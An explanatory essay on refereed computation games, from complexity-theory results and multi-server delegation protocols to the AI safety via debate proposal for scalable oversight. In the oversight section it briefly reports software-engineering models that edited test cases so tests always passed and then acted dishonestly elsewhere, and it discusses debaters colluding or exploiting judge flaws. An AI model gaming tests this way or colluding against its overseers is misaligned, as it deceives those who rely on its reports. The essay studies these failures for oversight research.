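# From refereed computation games to AI safety via debate

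## How a weak referee can check stronger machines

In a refereed game, two powerful parties who disagree argue before a much weaker referee, under rules that let the honest party win. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked on such games since the 1980s. Computer scientists later used them to settle disputes over calculations that a customer had handed to rented machines. Irving, Christiano and Amodei brought the idea to AI safety in *AI safety via debate* (2018), where they proposed having two AI models argue over a question while a person judges.

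### A dispute over a sum

Two machines add up the same column of eight numbers. Machine A reports a total of 30, and machine B reports 31. The referee also has the column, but has time for only one addition. It can still find the machine that is wrong if both machines kept their running totals.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
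| A's running total | 3 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| B's running total | 3 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 29 | 31 |

The referee can settle the dispute without reading the whole table. It asks both machines for the total after four numbers, and both answer 17, so it looks in the second half. After six numbers, A answers 22 and B answers 23. After five, both answer 18. The dispute is therefore about adding the sixth number, 4, to 18. The referee does that addition, gets 22, and rules against B. This procedure is called bisection. Each question halves the stretch in dispute, so a column of a million numbers takes about twenty questions and still only one addition.

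B can change where the referee finds the error by choosing different false totals, but it can't prevent the referee from finding it. Both machines start from zero and end at different totals, so at some step they agree on the total before it and disagree on the total after it. If A added correctly throughout, the agreed total before that step is correct, and B's total after it is wrong.

The same procedure works for any program. *Specular* (2022), a design for checking computations on a blockchain, describes a client that gives one computation to two servers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the client repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation by comparing short cryptographic fingerprints of the servers' intermediate states, until only one instruction is left and it can run that instruction itself.

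Most of the field's vocabulary fits this example. The machines are provers, powerful parties that each try to convince the referee, which many papers call a verifier. The list of running totals is a transcript, the written record of every step, and the single addition is the one-step check. When the provers are AI models or people arguing in words, they are called debaters, and a referee who decides by judgement instead of fixed rules is called a judge. The one-step check is then also a matter of judgement.

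Walfish and Blumberg observe in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that a false output has no valid transcript, because some entry must break the rules. But a referee who reads the entire transcript to find that entry does as much work as running the program. A second prover with an incentive to expose the error can save the referee this work, sometimes without any halving. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) treat the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. One prover, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs, and the referee looks up those three values. For a circuit of a million gates, the referee reads about 23 bits, 20 of which give the gate's address.

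Two guarantees make such a procedure trustworthy. Completeness means that a true claim wins against any opponent, and soundness means that a false claim loses to an honest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines them by requiring the referee to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* when an honest prover defends it, and a false claim with probability at most *s* when an honest prover attacks it, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below. The dispute over the column has *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. If the procedure involves chance, *c* and *s* may be closer together, and the referee can then repeat the game and take the majority verdict.

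Neither guarantee holds if both provers are dishonest. If both machines report the same wrong total, the referee has no disagreement to investigate. *Specular* therefore assumes that the servers do not collude and that at least one is honest. The corresponding assumption for AI models is that the two have equal abilities and that one of them tells the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that this assumption may be unrealistic.

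### P, NP and PSPACE

The referee could have added the column alone with a little more time. Other problems are so hard that no realistic amount of extra time would help. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes, and they count a method as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. P is the class of problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether two numbers have a common divisor greater than one, which Euclid's algorithm does in a number of steps proportional to their number of digits. A polynomial-time referee can decide every problem in P without help.

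Now suppose the referee has one prover, who may hand over a piece of evidence. The question might be whether there is a round trip through a list of cities that is no longer than a given limit. Nobody knows a fast method that always answers this, but a prover who has found such a trip can write it down, and the referee only has to add up the distances. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a referee can check in polynomial time. If every trip exceeds the limit, there is no obvious short way to prove it, and whether short evidence for a "no" always exists is an open question.

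An opponent helps with this. When one prover claims that no trip fits the budget, the referee can ask the other to produce one, and can take a failure to do so as support for the claim. Longer exchanges settle harder questions. The first player can force a win in a board game if they have a first move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on until they win. A document covering every reply would be impossibly long, but two players can play the game and the referee can count the score.

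The mathematical version replaces the board with a logical formula. One prover, the defender, sets the variables that follow "there exists", the other, the attacker, sets those that follow "for every", and the referee works out whether the finished formula is true. In the statement "for every *x* there exists a *y* such that *x* or *y* is true", the attacker's best move is to make *x* false, but the defender then makes *y* true and wins. Deciding which side can force a win in such games is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, however long that takes. The same holds for a version of Go on boards of any size. The referee's verdict is reliable only if the side with a winning strategy plays it.

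Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2^*n*, which resembles the column of numbers. A machine can do this by testing every number in turn and keeping only a counter, which takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. In a dispute, Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, at least one half's count must be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until a single number is left, and the referee tests whether it is prime, a problem in P. For *n* = 100, the range holds more than 10^30 numbers, and the dispute ends after about a hundred rounds.

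Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. If they were equal, the referee could in principle do without provers, but almost all complexity theorists expect that they are not. In NP, the prover gives the referee a single document and says nothing more. Adi Shamir published a theorem in 1992 showing that a referee can check every problem in PSPACE by asking a single prover of unlimited power random questions over many rounds. Competition between provers is therefore convenient but not necessary for problems with an exact mathematical definition. There is a stronger reason to have two provers when the computation depends on human judgement.

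### A person as a black box

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can query as it runs. The program sends a question and receives a yes or no in one step, without seeing how the oracle produced the answer. Formally, an oracle is a function from bit strings to 0 or 1.

Theorems about AI debate represent the judge as a human-judgement oracle because nobody can write out the code by which a person decides whether a contract clause is clear. The only way to learn the answer is to ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the single-prover result, Shamir's theorem, is false in general once the computation can query a black box, because its proof requires access to the inner workings of the computation being checked. Bisection between competing provers doesn't require this access, because it narrows the dispute to one step that can be checked mechanically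 or with a single question to the oracle.

One example is a researcher who wants to know from the existing literature whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search for studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and fit a statistical model. Fitting the model is arithmetic, but the oracle must judge whether a study has a clear flaw. If the debaters disagree about one excluded study, human raters need to look at only that study. The debaters consult the oracle too, in the sense that a model trained on human writing can predict what people would say. Only the judge's questions take human time, which is why their number matters in the theorems.

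The model is convenient but leaves out a good deal. In its simplest form, the oracle's answer is correct by definition, so the judge cannot be mistaken, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that any real oracle is likely to be flawed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it. The black-box model doesn't capture this effect, because an oracle receives only the question, while a person may hear it after everything the debaters have said. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say that all earlier theory on debate shares the black-box assumption, and that researchers will have to relax it to extend the method much further.

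### The oversight problem

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good outputs, so someone or something has to judge which outputs are good. For some tasks an automatic test can do this, as when software passes its test cases or a proof checker accepts a proof. For many others a person has to decide, and the output may be too long or too difficult for that person to judge. A single misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but paying experts to read every contract that a model drafts in training would be prohibitively expensive. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out a social-science project. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then report the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to detect this by evaluating the full output directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) identifies two problems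 that arise when people cannot compute an answer themselves: it is unclear how to train a model to compute it, and how to check that a trained model does. Researchers call the search for solutions scalable oversight.

The available substitutes are imperfect because human labels are expensive and labels from other models can be brittle, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. Bad verdicts also do lasting damage. Li and colleagues cite software-engineering models that learned to edit test cases so the tests always passed. In some instances, the models then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

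### Running the program and getting the right answer

Showing that a machine ran the agreed program does not show that its answer is right, or good. The dispute over the column establishes only that its eight numbers add up to 30. If a clerk had copied one of them wrongly from an invoice, both machines could add perfectly and the customer would still receive the wrong bill.

According to Walfish and Blumberg, a check of execution establishes that "this program executed on this input produces that output". The referee has to know the program and the input in advance, and the check doesn't show whether they were the right ones. This is enough for some purposes, but usually too little for a trained AI model. A check of execution could show that a particular network produced a particular prediction about how two proteins interact. To find out whether they do interact that way, a laboratory may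 have to synthesise the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) therefore judge the existing tools for verifying computations ill-suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even when the model's code is available.

Competing provers can still help with the second question if the referee can check facts for itself. In one protocol that Canetti and colleagues describe, the referee wants to know which of two models predicts better. It draws a sample of cases and has both provers report the true result and both models' predictions for each. If the reports differ anywhere, the referee needs to check only one disputed value, by experiment if necessary, and then uses the figures from the prover who was right about it. The experiment settles the dispute as the single addition did for the column, but it tests a claim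 about proteins rather than about a program.

AI debate falls somewhere between these cases. When the agreed procedure includes questions to a human-judgement oracle, following it faithfully means reaching the conclusion that a patient human reader would reach by the same steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly describe their protocols as checks that an answer came from a reasoning process the judge would endorse. The quality of the answer therefore depends on that process. If every rater would overlook a flaw in a caffeine study, the debater who includes the study has followed the procedure correctly and wins.

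*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises another difficulty. An AI model's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people don't know. If the model learned such a fact from a vast amount of data, it may have no sequence of small steps to show a referee.

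## Refereed games and disputes over exact computations

When a computation breaks down into small steps, two opponents can help a weak referee a great deal. Between 1981 and 1997, complexity theorists worked out how much this help depends on what the opponents can see. A referee who follows a public argument can decide every problem in PSPACE, while one who questions each side privately over many rounds can decide every problem in a class that is probably larger.

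### Public arguments

Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer laid the foundation in *Alternation* (1981), which studied theoretical machines that switch between two kinds of choice. One kind succeeds if at least one option leads to acceptance, and the other only if every option does, like the "there exists" and "for every" of the formula game. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) presents the model as an argument between two provers with unlimited computing power. Player 1 claims that the answer for an input is yes, and player 0 claims that it is no. They take turns writing messages, and each sees everything the other has written. The number of rounds and the length of each message are polynomial in the length of the input. The referee stays silent until the end, then reads the whole transcript and picks the winner with a polynomial-time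 calculation that uses no randomness. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that the problems this referee can decide, if the player who is right plays well, are exactly those in PSPACE.

Half of the theorem is straightforward. A machine can work out who wins such a game by exploring the tree of possible moves one branch at a time. There are exponentially many branches, but the machine needs to remember only the current one, so polynomial memory is enough.

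The other half relies on bisection, which lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate with a game about paths. One prover claims that a path leads from point *s* to point *t* in a network of 2^*n* + 1 points, and marks a point *m* supposedly on it. The other prover chooses which half to doubt, from *s* to *m* or from *m* to *t*, and they continue with that half. After *n* rounds, the first prover wins if the two remaining points are the same or a single link joins them. If there is a path, it has at most 2^*n* links, and the first prover wins by always marking the middle of the part still in question. If there is no path, at least one half of the claim is false in every round, and the second prover wins by always choosing a false half.

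This game applies to computations if each point is a snapshot of a machine's entire memory and each link is one step of its program. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, but the game can still cover the whole computation because each snapshot fits in a prover's message. The provers need their unlimited power because they must know an exponentially long path to mark its middle.

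Feigenbaum describes Christos Papadimitriou's "games against nature", in which player 0 only tosses coins. The referee must accept a true claim with probability at least one half and a false claim with probability below one half, and the class is still PSPACE. It remains PSPACE if the referee must accept true claims with probability at least two thirds and false claims with probability at most one third. This second result is harder to prove, and Shamir used it to show that a single prover is enough.

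Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz arrived at the same class in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1988). Their referee consults an adviser with unlimited computing power, but an adversary can corrupt messages on the line between them. As long as some of the adviser's messages arrive intact, a polynomial-time referee can decide every problem in PSPACE without randomness, and no others even with private coin tosses. A client who hires several servers, knowing only that one of them is honest, is in a similar position.

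### A referee who reads only a few bits

These referees read everything the provers write. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a referee doesn't have to read everything. They give the example of a voter who only has time to catch a few moments of a debate between two candidates.

In a probabilistically checkable debate system, the two provers write their moves in turn and in full view of each other, as before. When they have finished, the referee tosses coins to choose which bits of the transcript to read. The choice may depend on the input and the coins but not on the values of the bits. If the claim is true and player 1 plays correctly, the referee must always accept it. If the claim is false and player 0 plays correctly, the referee may accept it at most half the time.

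Condon and colleagues prove that PSPACE = PCD(log *n*, 1). This means that a problem is in PSPACE exactly when it has a probabilistically checkable debate (PCD) in which the referee tosses at most a fixed multiple of log *n* coins, where *n* is the length of the input, and reads at most a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. They also show that letting the referee read more bits, with the same limit on coins, does not extend the class beyond PSPACE.

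A referee who read only a few random bits of an ordinary transcript could easily miss a single false bit. The players therefore write their moves in an error-correcting code, in which the encodings of any two different messages differ in a large share of their positions. One part of the proof shows how a referee who would otherwise read several whole rounds can read only several bits instead. After the last ordinary round, player 1 adds a proof that either the original referee would have accepted the decoded moves or player 0 encoded some move badly. The new referee can check this proof by reading it at a few random places. A person would hardly be able to act as this referee, because isolated bits of an algebraic code are meaningless to a human reader.

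The code also makes the debate longer. Drucker later reduced this added length in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. For an ordinary debate defined by circuits of size *s*, the checkable version has a total length of about *s*, up to logarithmic factors. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon and colleagues studied debates in which player 0 picks every move at random, which also capture exactly PSPACE.

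Condon and colleagues also used the theorem to prove a result outside debates. It concerns the largest number of clauses in a formula that player 1 can be sure of satisfying whatever player 0 does. Even estimating this number to within a certain constant factor is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Questions in private

A referee can learn more if it keeps the provers apart. Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor studied games in which each prover communicates only with the referee, which decides how much to reveal about its exchanges with the other prover. As in rock-paper-scissors, a prover that always plays the same way may lose to an opponent that anticipates it, so each prover picks its strategy at random before the game begins.

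If both provers can remember everything they have sent and received, the class is exactly EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is provably larger than P. In this first result, however, the referee's chance of accepting could be barely above one half for a true claim and barely below it for a false one, a difference too small to detect with any feasible number of repetitions.

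In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied the more useful case, in which the referee accepts true claims with probability at least two thirds and false ones with probability at most one third. With polynomially many rounds of private questions, the class of problems these games can decide is again EXP. With a single round, in which the referee sends each prover one question and gets one answer, it is PSPACE. One private exchange with each prover can therefore replace a public argument of many rounds.

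According to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes, the referee has to prepare both questions in advance, so it cannot use one prover's answer to choose the other's question. The catalogue gives the equality with PSPACE only for the "unrelativized" case, meaning without a black-box oracle that everyone can query. Very little is known about the numbers of rounds in between. For example, it is an open question whether any constant number of rounds still gives PSPACE.

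Forgetful provers help the referee even more. If player 1 cannot remember the whole exchange but player 0 can, the class of problems the referee can decide becomes NEXP, in which every "yes" answer has evidence that may be exponentially long. A prover that has forgotten earlier questions cannot adjust its later answers to fit them. Cross-examination in AI debate, where the judge questions separate copies of a debater, uses the same idea.

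### Hiring several servers

Someone who rents computers needs a protocol that works even if the servers can do little more than the computation they were hired for. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) gave such a protocol for any efficiently computable function, and they developed it further in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The client gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer if at least one is honest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that a majority vote would need most of the servers to be honest.

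The protocol resembles the path game, but a server's memory may hold gigabytes, far too much to send in every round, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, here 32 bytes, and it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, note that hashing also removed the need for private channels between the referee and the servers.

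The server builds a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, from its memory. It hashes each word separately, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. This last hash, the root, commits the server to every word. To prove later which word stood at a given address, the server supplies the word and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the referee recalculates the path up to the root. For a memory of 2^30 words, about 8 gigabytes, the proof needs 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. If the server had hashed its whole memory at once, the referee would need all of that memory to check a single word.

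Suppose that servers A and B both run a program of 2^30 steps, about a billion, on a machine with that much memory. The client chose the program and the input, so everyone knows the root of the starting state. Each server runs the program to the end and sends the root of its final state. If the two roots match, the client accepts the result, and the servers have done almost no extra work. In this case the roots differ, because B corrupted its memory at step 700,000,000 and its states have differed from A's ever since. The referee asks both servers for the root at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and repeats this until one step is left.

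| Round | Referee asks for the root after step | The two roots | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | match | 536,870,912 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | differ | 268,435,456 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | match | 134,217,728 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | differ | 67,108,864 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 30 | 699,999,999 | match | 1 |

In each round the referee sends a four-byte step number, and each server replies with a 32-byte root. All 30 rounds total about two kilobytes.

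The servers now agree on the state before step 700,000,000 and disagree on the state after it. The referee asks A for an access log of that step, which lists the address, value and neighbouring hashes of every word of memory the instruction reads or writes. The referee then executes the instruction itself. For each word read, it checks that the address in the log is right and that the word is consistent with the current root. For each word written, it checks the old word in the same way and calculates the new root. A wins if the final root is the one A claimed, and otherwise B wins. A typical instruction might need four log entries, or about four kilobytes. In total, the referee receives about six kilobytes and executes one instruction to settle a dispute over a billion steps.

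Nehab and Teixeira give general formulas for the work involved when a program takes *t* steps on a machine with *s* words of memory and each hash has size *k*. The referee's work grows as *k* log *t* + *k* log *s*, where the first term comes from the search and the second from the final step. The servers' work grows as *t* + *ks* log *t*. A server keeps a copy of its state at the start of the disputed stretch, so it reruns at most half the program, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to no more than one full run. The *ks* log *t* term comes from hashing its memory again in each round.

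### Why the honest server can always locate the error

Server A doesn't need to locate B's error. It answers every question from its own run of the program, and the search ends at a false step of B's for the same reason as in the dispute over the column of numbers. B would not benefit if the referee asked for B's access log instead of A's, because B would need two different pieces of data with the same hash to make a wrong step look valid.

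In the path game, a prover may have to know whether any route exists through an exponentially large network before it can tell which half of a claim is false. An honest server only has to run the agreed program, which it was hired to do anyway, and repeat parts of it in a dispute. It can then check the other side's claims against its own correct run. An honest debater arguing about a contract or a scientific study may have no such correct answer to check against.

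### Working systems and their costs

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum first described their protocol for Turing machines, the simplified model of a computer used in complexity theory. They adapted it to X86, the instruction set of most personal computers, and built a prototype, Quin, for Windows programs. They tested Quin on live cloud servers with several parameter settings and found it practical, and efficient for both the client and the servers.

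Nehab and Teixeira measured a later system based on the same protocol. They ran Linux on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. Their test program calculated electricity bills for 100 households in an imaginary energy market. It unpacked a day of minute-by-minute meter readings, checked the households' digital signatures and worked out the bills in a database, which took 10,248,000,888 instructions. Without hashing, the run took 109 seconds. Computing the necessary hashes raised this to 250 seconds on one core, or 163 seconds on eight. In a tournament, one honest party then beat 300 dishonest ones. Each match took about eight minutes on a single core, and the whole tournament took 128 minutes with every party running on the same computer.

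*Verde* applies refereed delegation to the training of neural networks. Here the state is the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and some bookkeeping for the training method. The servers save this state at intervals and send the referee its hashes. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the servers rerun the stretch leading up to it, saving at shorter intervals, until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step. Arun and colleagues have the servers send all the hashes at once instead of using halving, because this is quicker with fewer than 100 hashes at each stage.

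Saving states more often reduces the training that the servers must rerun but takes more storage. With 20 saved states at each stage, the servers rerun less than 6% of the training, and storing the weights of a model with eight billion parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 saved states, they rerun about 1% but need a few terabytes. Once the dispute has been narrowed to one training step, a second search finds the first operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the servers disagree. The referee carries out only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

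Two servers doing the same work use at least twice as much computation as one. Arun and colleagues put the total overhead at less than tenfold. A client with a single server could ask for a cryptographic proof that the computation is correct, but when Arun and colleagues compared the methods in 2025, producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. Using competing servers takes much less, but the client has to trust that at least one of them is honest.

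For some computations, the client can avoid the long exchange. *Refereed delegation of computation* includes a one-round protocol for problems that log-space uniform NC circuits can solve. "NC" means that the circuit has few layers, so many processors working in parallel could finish quickly, and "log-space uniform" means that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit's description. The protocol builds on the algebraic methods of Feige and Kilian, which turn logical operations into equations over numbers. Its security is statistical, so even a server with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of deceiving the client. The protocol with hashes, by contrast, is secure only against servers that cannot find two inputs with the same hash. At the time, every known one-round protocol for a single server also depended on limits to the server's computing power.

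### The conditions for an exact dispute

The hash-based protocol's guarantee depends on an agreed program, deterministic execution, binding commitments, a mechanical check and at least one honest party.

The parties have to agree on the program and its input before they start, or their first roots won't match and the search cannot begin. For the electricity bills, the starting state held the whole operating system, the households' certificates and the compressed meter data. In *Verde*, the client specifies the network's structure, its initial weights, the training data and the settings of the training method.

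Execution is deterministic if the same program always passes through the same states. Ordinary software may not be deterministic if it reads a clock or a network connection, so Nehab and Teixeira's emulator cuts the program off from outside sources of randomness. Neural networks may not be deterministic either, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of additions can then change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Graphics processors of different makes may add the same numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can end up with different weights, and the referee would rule against one of them. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that forces every processor to use the same order. It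 slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and training and running a small Llama language model by about 60%.

Commitments have to be binding so that no party can change its answers after seeing where the search is heading. *Verde* builds the hash for each training step from the hashes of all the operations in that step, which prevents a server from giving one account of the step in the first search and another in the second. With more than two parties, how much they commit to at the start also matters. Nehab and Teixeira considered a knockout tournament in which parties who claim the same final state form a team. A dishonest party could join the honest team, answer the referee's questions wrongly, and lose on purpose. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by having each party commit at the start to a hash tree over the states at every step. All members of a team are then bound to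 the same answers, so any of them can answer for the others.

The disputed step can be one processor instruction, as in Nehab and Teixeira's system, or a calculation that takes dozens of megabytes of memory, as it may be in *Verde*. Whatever its size, the referee must check it mechanically, so that the referee and an honest party always get the same result. Otherwise, a disagreement about the step would not prove that either party had cheated. An AI debate that ends in a human judgement cannot fully meet this condition.

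Finally, at least one honest party has to take part and answer on time, since Nehab and Teixeira's referee eliminates anyone who misses a deadline. Arun and colleagues explain that if every server is dishonest and each returns a different result, the protocol exposes all but one, and the client accepts that server's wrong answer. Hiring more servers makes this less likely, but each one has to run the whole program.

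## The 2018 theorem that applied competing provers to AI

When servers dispute a computation, they have an agreed program, and the referee can check one step of it mechanically. Most questions people ask an AI model have no agreed program and no step that can be checked this way. Irving and colleagues kept the two competing provers but let a person decide the winner. They supported the proposal with a theorem about an idealised debate, in which an algorithm replaces the person and both debaters play perfectly.

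### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, such as whether to interview a job applicant called Eve, along with her CV and links to her past work. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and, unlike opposing lawyers, may both give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

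The debaters learn by self-play, the way the program AlphaZero learned Go. One model plays both sides, and training reinforces whatever wins. Using one model keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. To save the judges' time, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

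Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. All possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, but the judge sees only one path. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose the strongest move at every turn.

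Some questions are too large for the judge to read, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory in cosmology. The debaters can then reveal small parts of the picture, as long as they cannot falsify what they reveal.

### The central claim

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must defend every part of an argument, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the claim is true in any particular setting. Their evidence in 2018 was the theorem, some informal games between people, and a small experiment in which an image classifier acted as the judge.

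*AI safety via debate* expresses three hopes that do not follow from the theorem. The first is that, if the claim holds, both debaters will be honest at every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only their own. The others are that self-play will find such an equilibrium and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

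Some questions will be too hard for any debate of practical length, so the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. For example, Alice might say that a board game will last too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves. She and Bob then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has justified her claim.

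### Why debate reaches PSPACE

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with *H*, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions a debate can decide then depend on the number of statements.

With no statements, *H* must answer alone, so it can decide only problems in P. With one statement, Alice supplies evidence *x*, such as a short round trip through a list of cities, and *H* checks it. The answer is yes if some *x* makes *H* output 1, which is the definition of NP.

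With two statements, Bob can reply with *y*. Alice wins if there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* outputs 1. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, where *x* is Alice's choice and *y* is any alternative that Bob might offer. Each further statement adds a quantifier, "there is" for Alice and "for every" for Bob. The classes of problems that debates of each fixed length can solve form the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody has proved that its higher levels contain more problems than its lower ones, but most complexity theorists expect they do.

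| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class | Corresponding training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P | Supervised learning (copying labelled answers) |
| 1 | there is an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) |
| 2 | there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| *n*, fixed | *n* alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP | *n*-round games |
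| Polynomial in the length of *q* | polynomially many alternating quantifiers | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The last row is the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues prove it in two sentences by citing Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*. The proof relies on the fact that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a quantified formula of polynomial length, and the path game shows why this is possible.

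A program whose entire memory fits in 50 bits has at most 2^50 different snapshots, about 10^15. If it returned to an earlier snapshot, it would loop forever, so if it halts, it does so within 2^50 steps. When Alice claims that the program ends in "yes", she and Bob can play the path game over its snapshots. Each midpoint Alice names corresponds to "there is", and each half Bob doubts corresponds to "for every". After 50 rounds they reach a single step, which *H* checks.

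By then Alice has written 2,500 bits and Bob 50. If each snapshot has *s* bits, the transcript has about *s*² bits, which is polynomial whenever *s* is polynomial.

A machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins a debate, as it can for the public arguments of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, so debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. Debate can also decide everything in PSPACE, so DEBATE = PSPACE.

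*H* reads the entire transcript, but the judge can read much less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debate run as usual and then apply their gate-by-gate check to *H*'s calculation. If *H* is a circuit of *m* gates, the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits. For any problem in PSPACE, that number grows logarithmically with the question's length. Condon and colleagues' referee needed even fewer bits of the transcript, but it tossed coins and could read the whole question without those bits being counted.

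### Counting primes below 2^20

In the prime-counting dispute of Irving and colleagues, suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes below 2^20, or 1,048,576. The correct count is 82,025, and she has mistakenly included 91, which is 7 × 13. In each round, she states the count for the lower half of the current range, the judge subtracts it from her total to get her count for the upper half, and Bob picks the half with the false count.

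| Halvings | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 0 to 524,287 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 0 to 262,143 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 13 | 0 to 127 | 32 | 31 |
| 14 | 64 to 127 | 14 | 13 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 90 to 91 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

After 20 halvings, only 91 is left. The judge tests whether it is prime, finds that it isn't, and rules for Bob. The judge has done 20 subtractions and one primality test, and never needed the column of true counts.

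The same method works for a simulation, such as a physics model that runs for an exponential number of steps, but only if the simulation is deterministic. Suppose each step includes a coin toss, and Alice reports 1,000 heads in a row. Any single toss could have landed heads, so Bob cannot point to a false step, even though the chance of the whole sequence is about 1 in 10^301.

Fixing all the random choices in advance, as part of the question, makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem holds again. Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic. They left open how to design a natural protocol for random simulations.

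### The sources of the theorem

The path game and the formula game were decades old by 2018, but *AI safety via debate* cites almost no complexity theory. It cites Sipser's textbook and a 1987 paper by Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko on computing the number of primes, but not *Alternation*, Feige and Kilian's work on refereed games, or the work on refereed delegation. Irving and colleagues later revised the paper to cite a different theorem from Sipser's book, but did not add any of the missing works. They may have known of these works without citing them.

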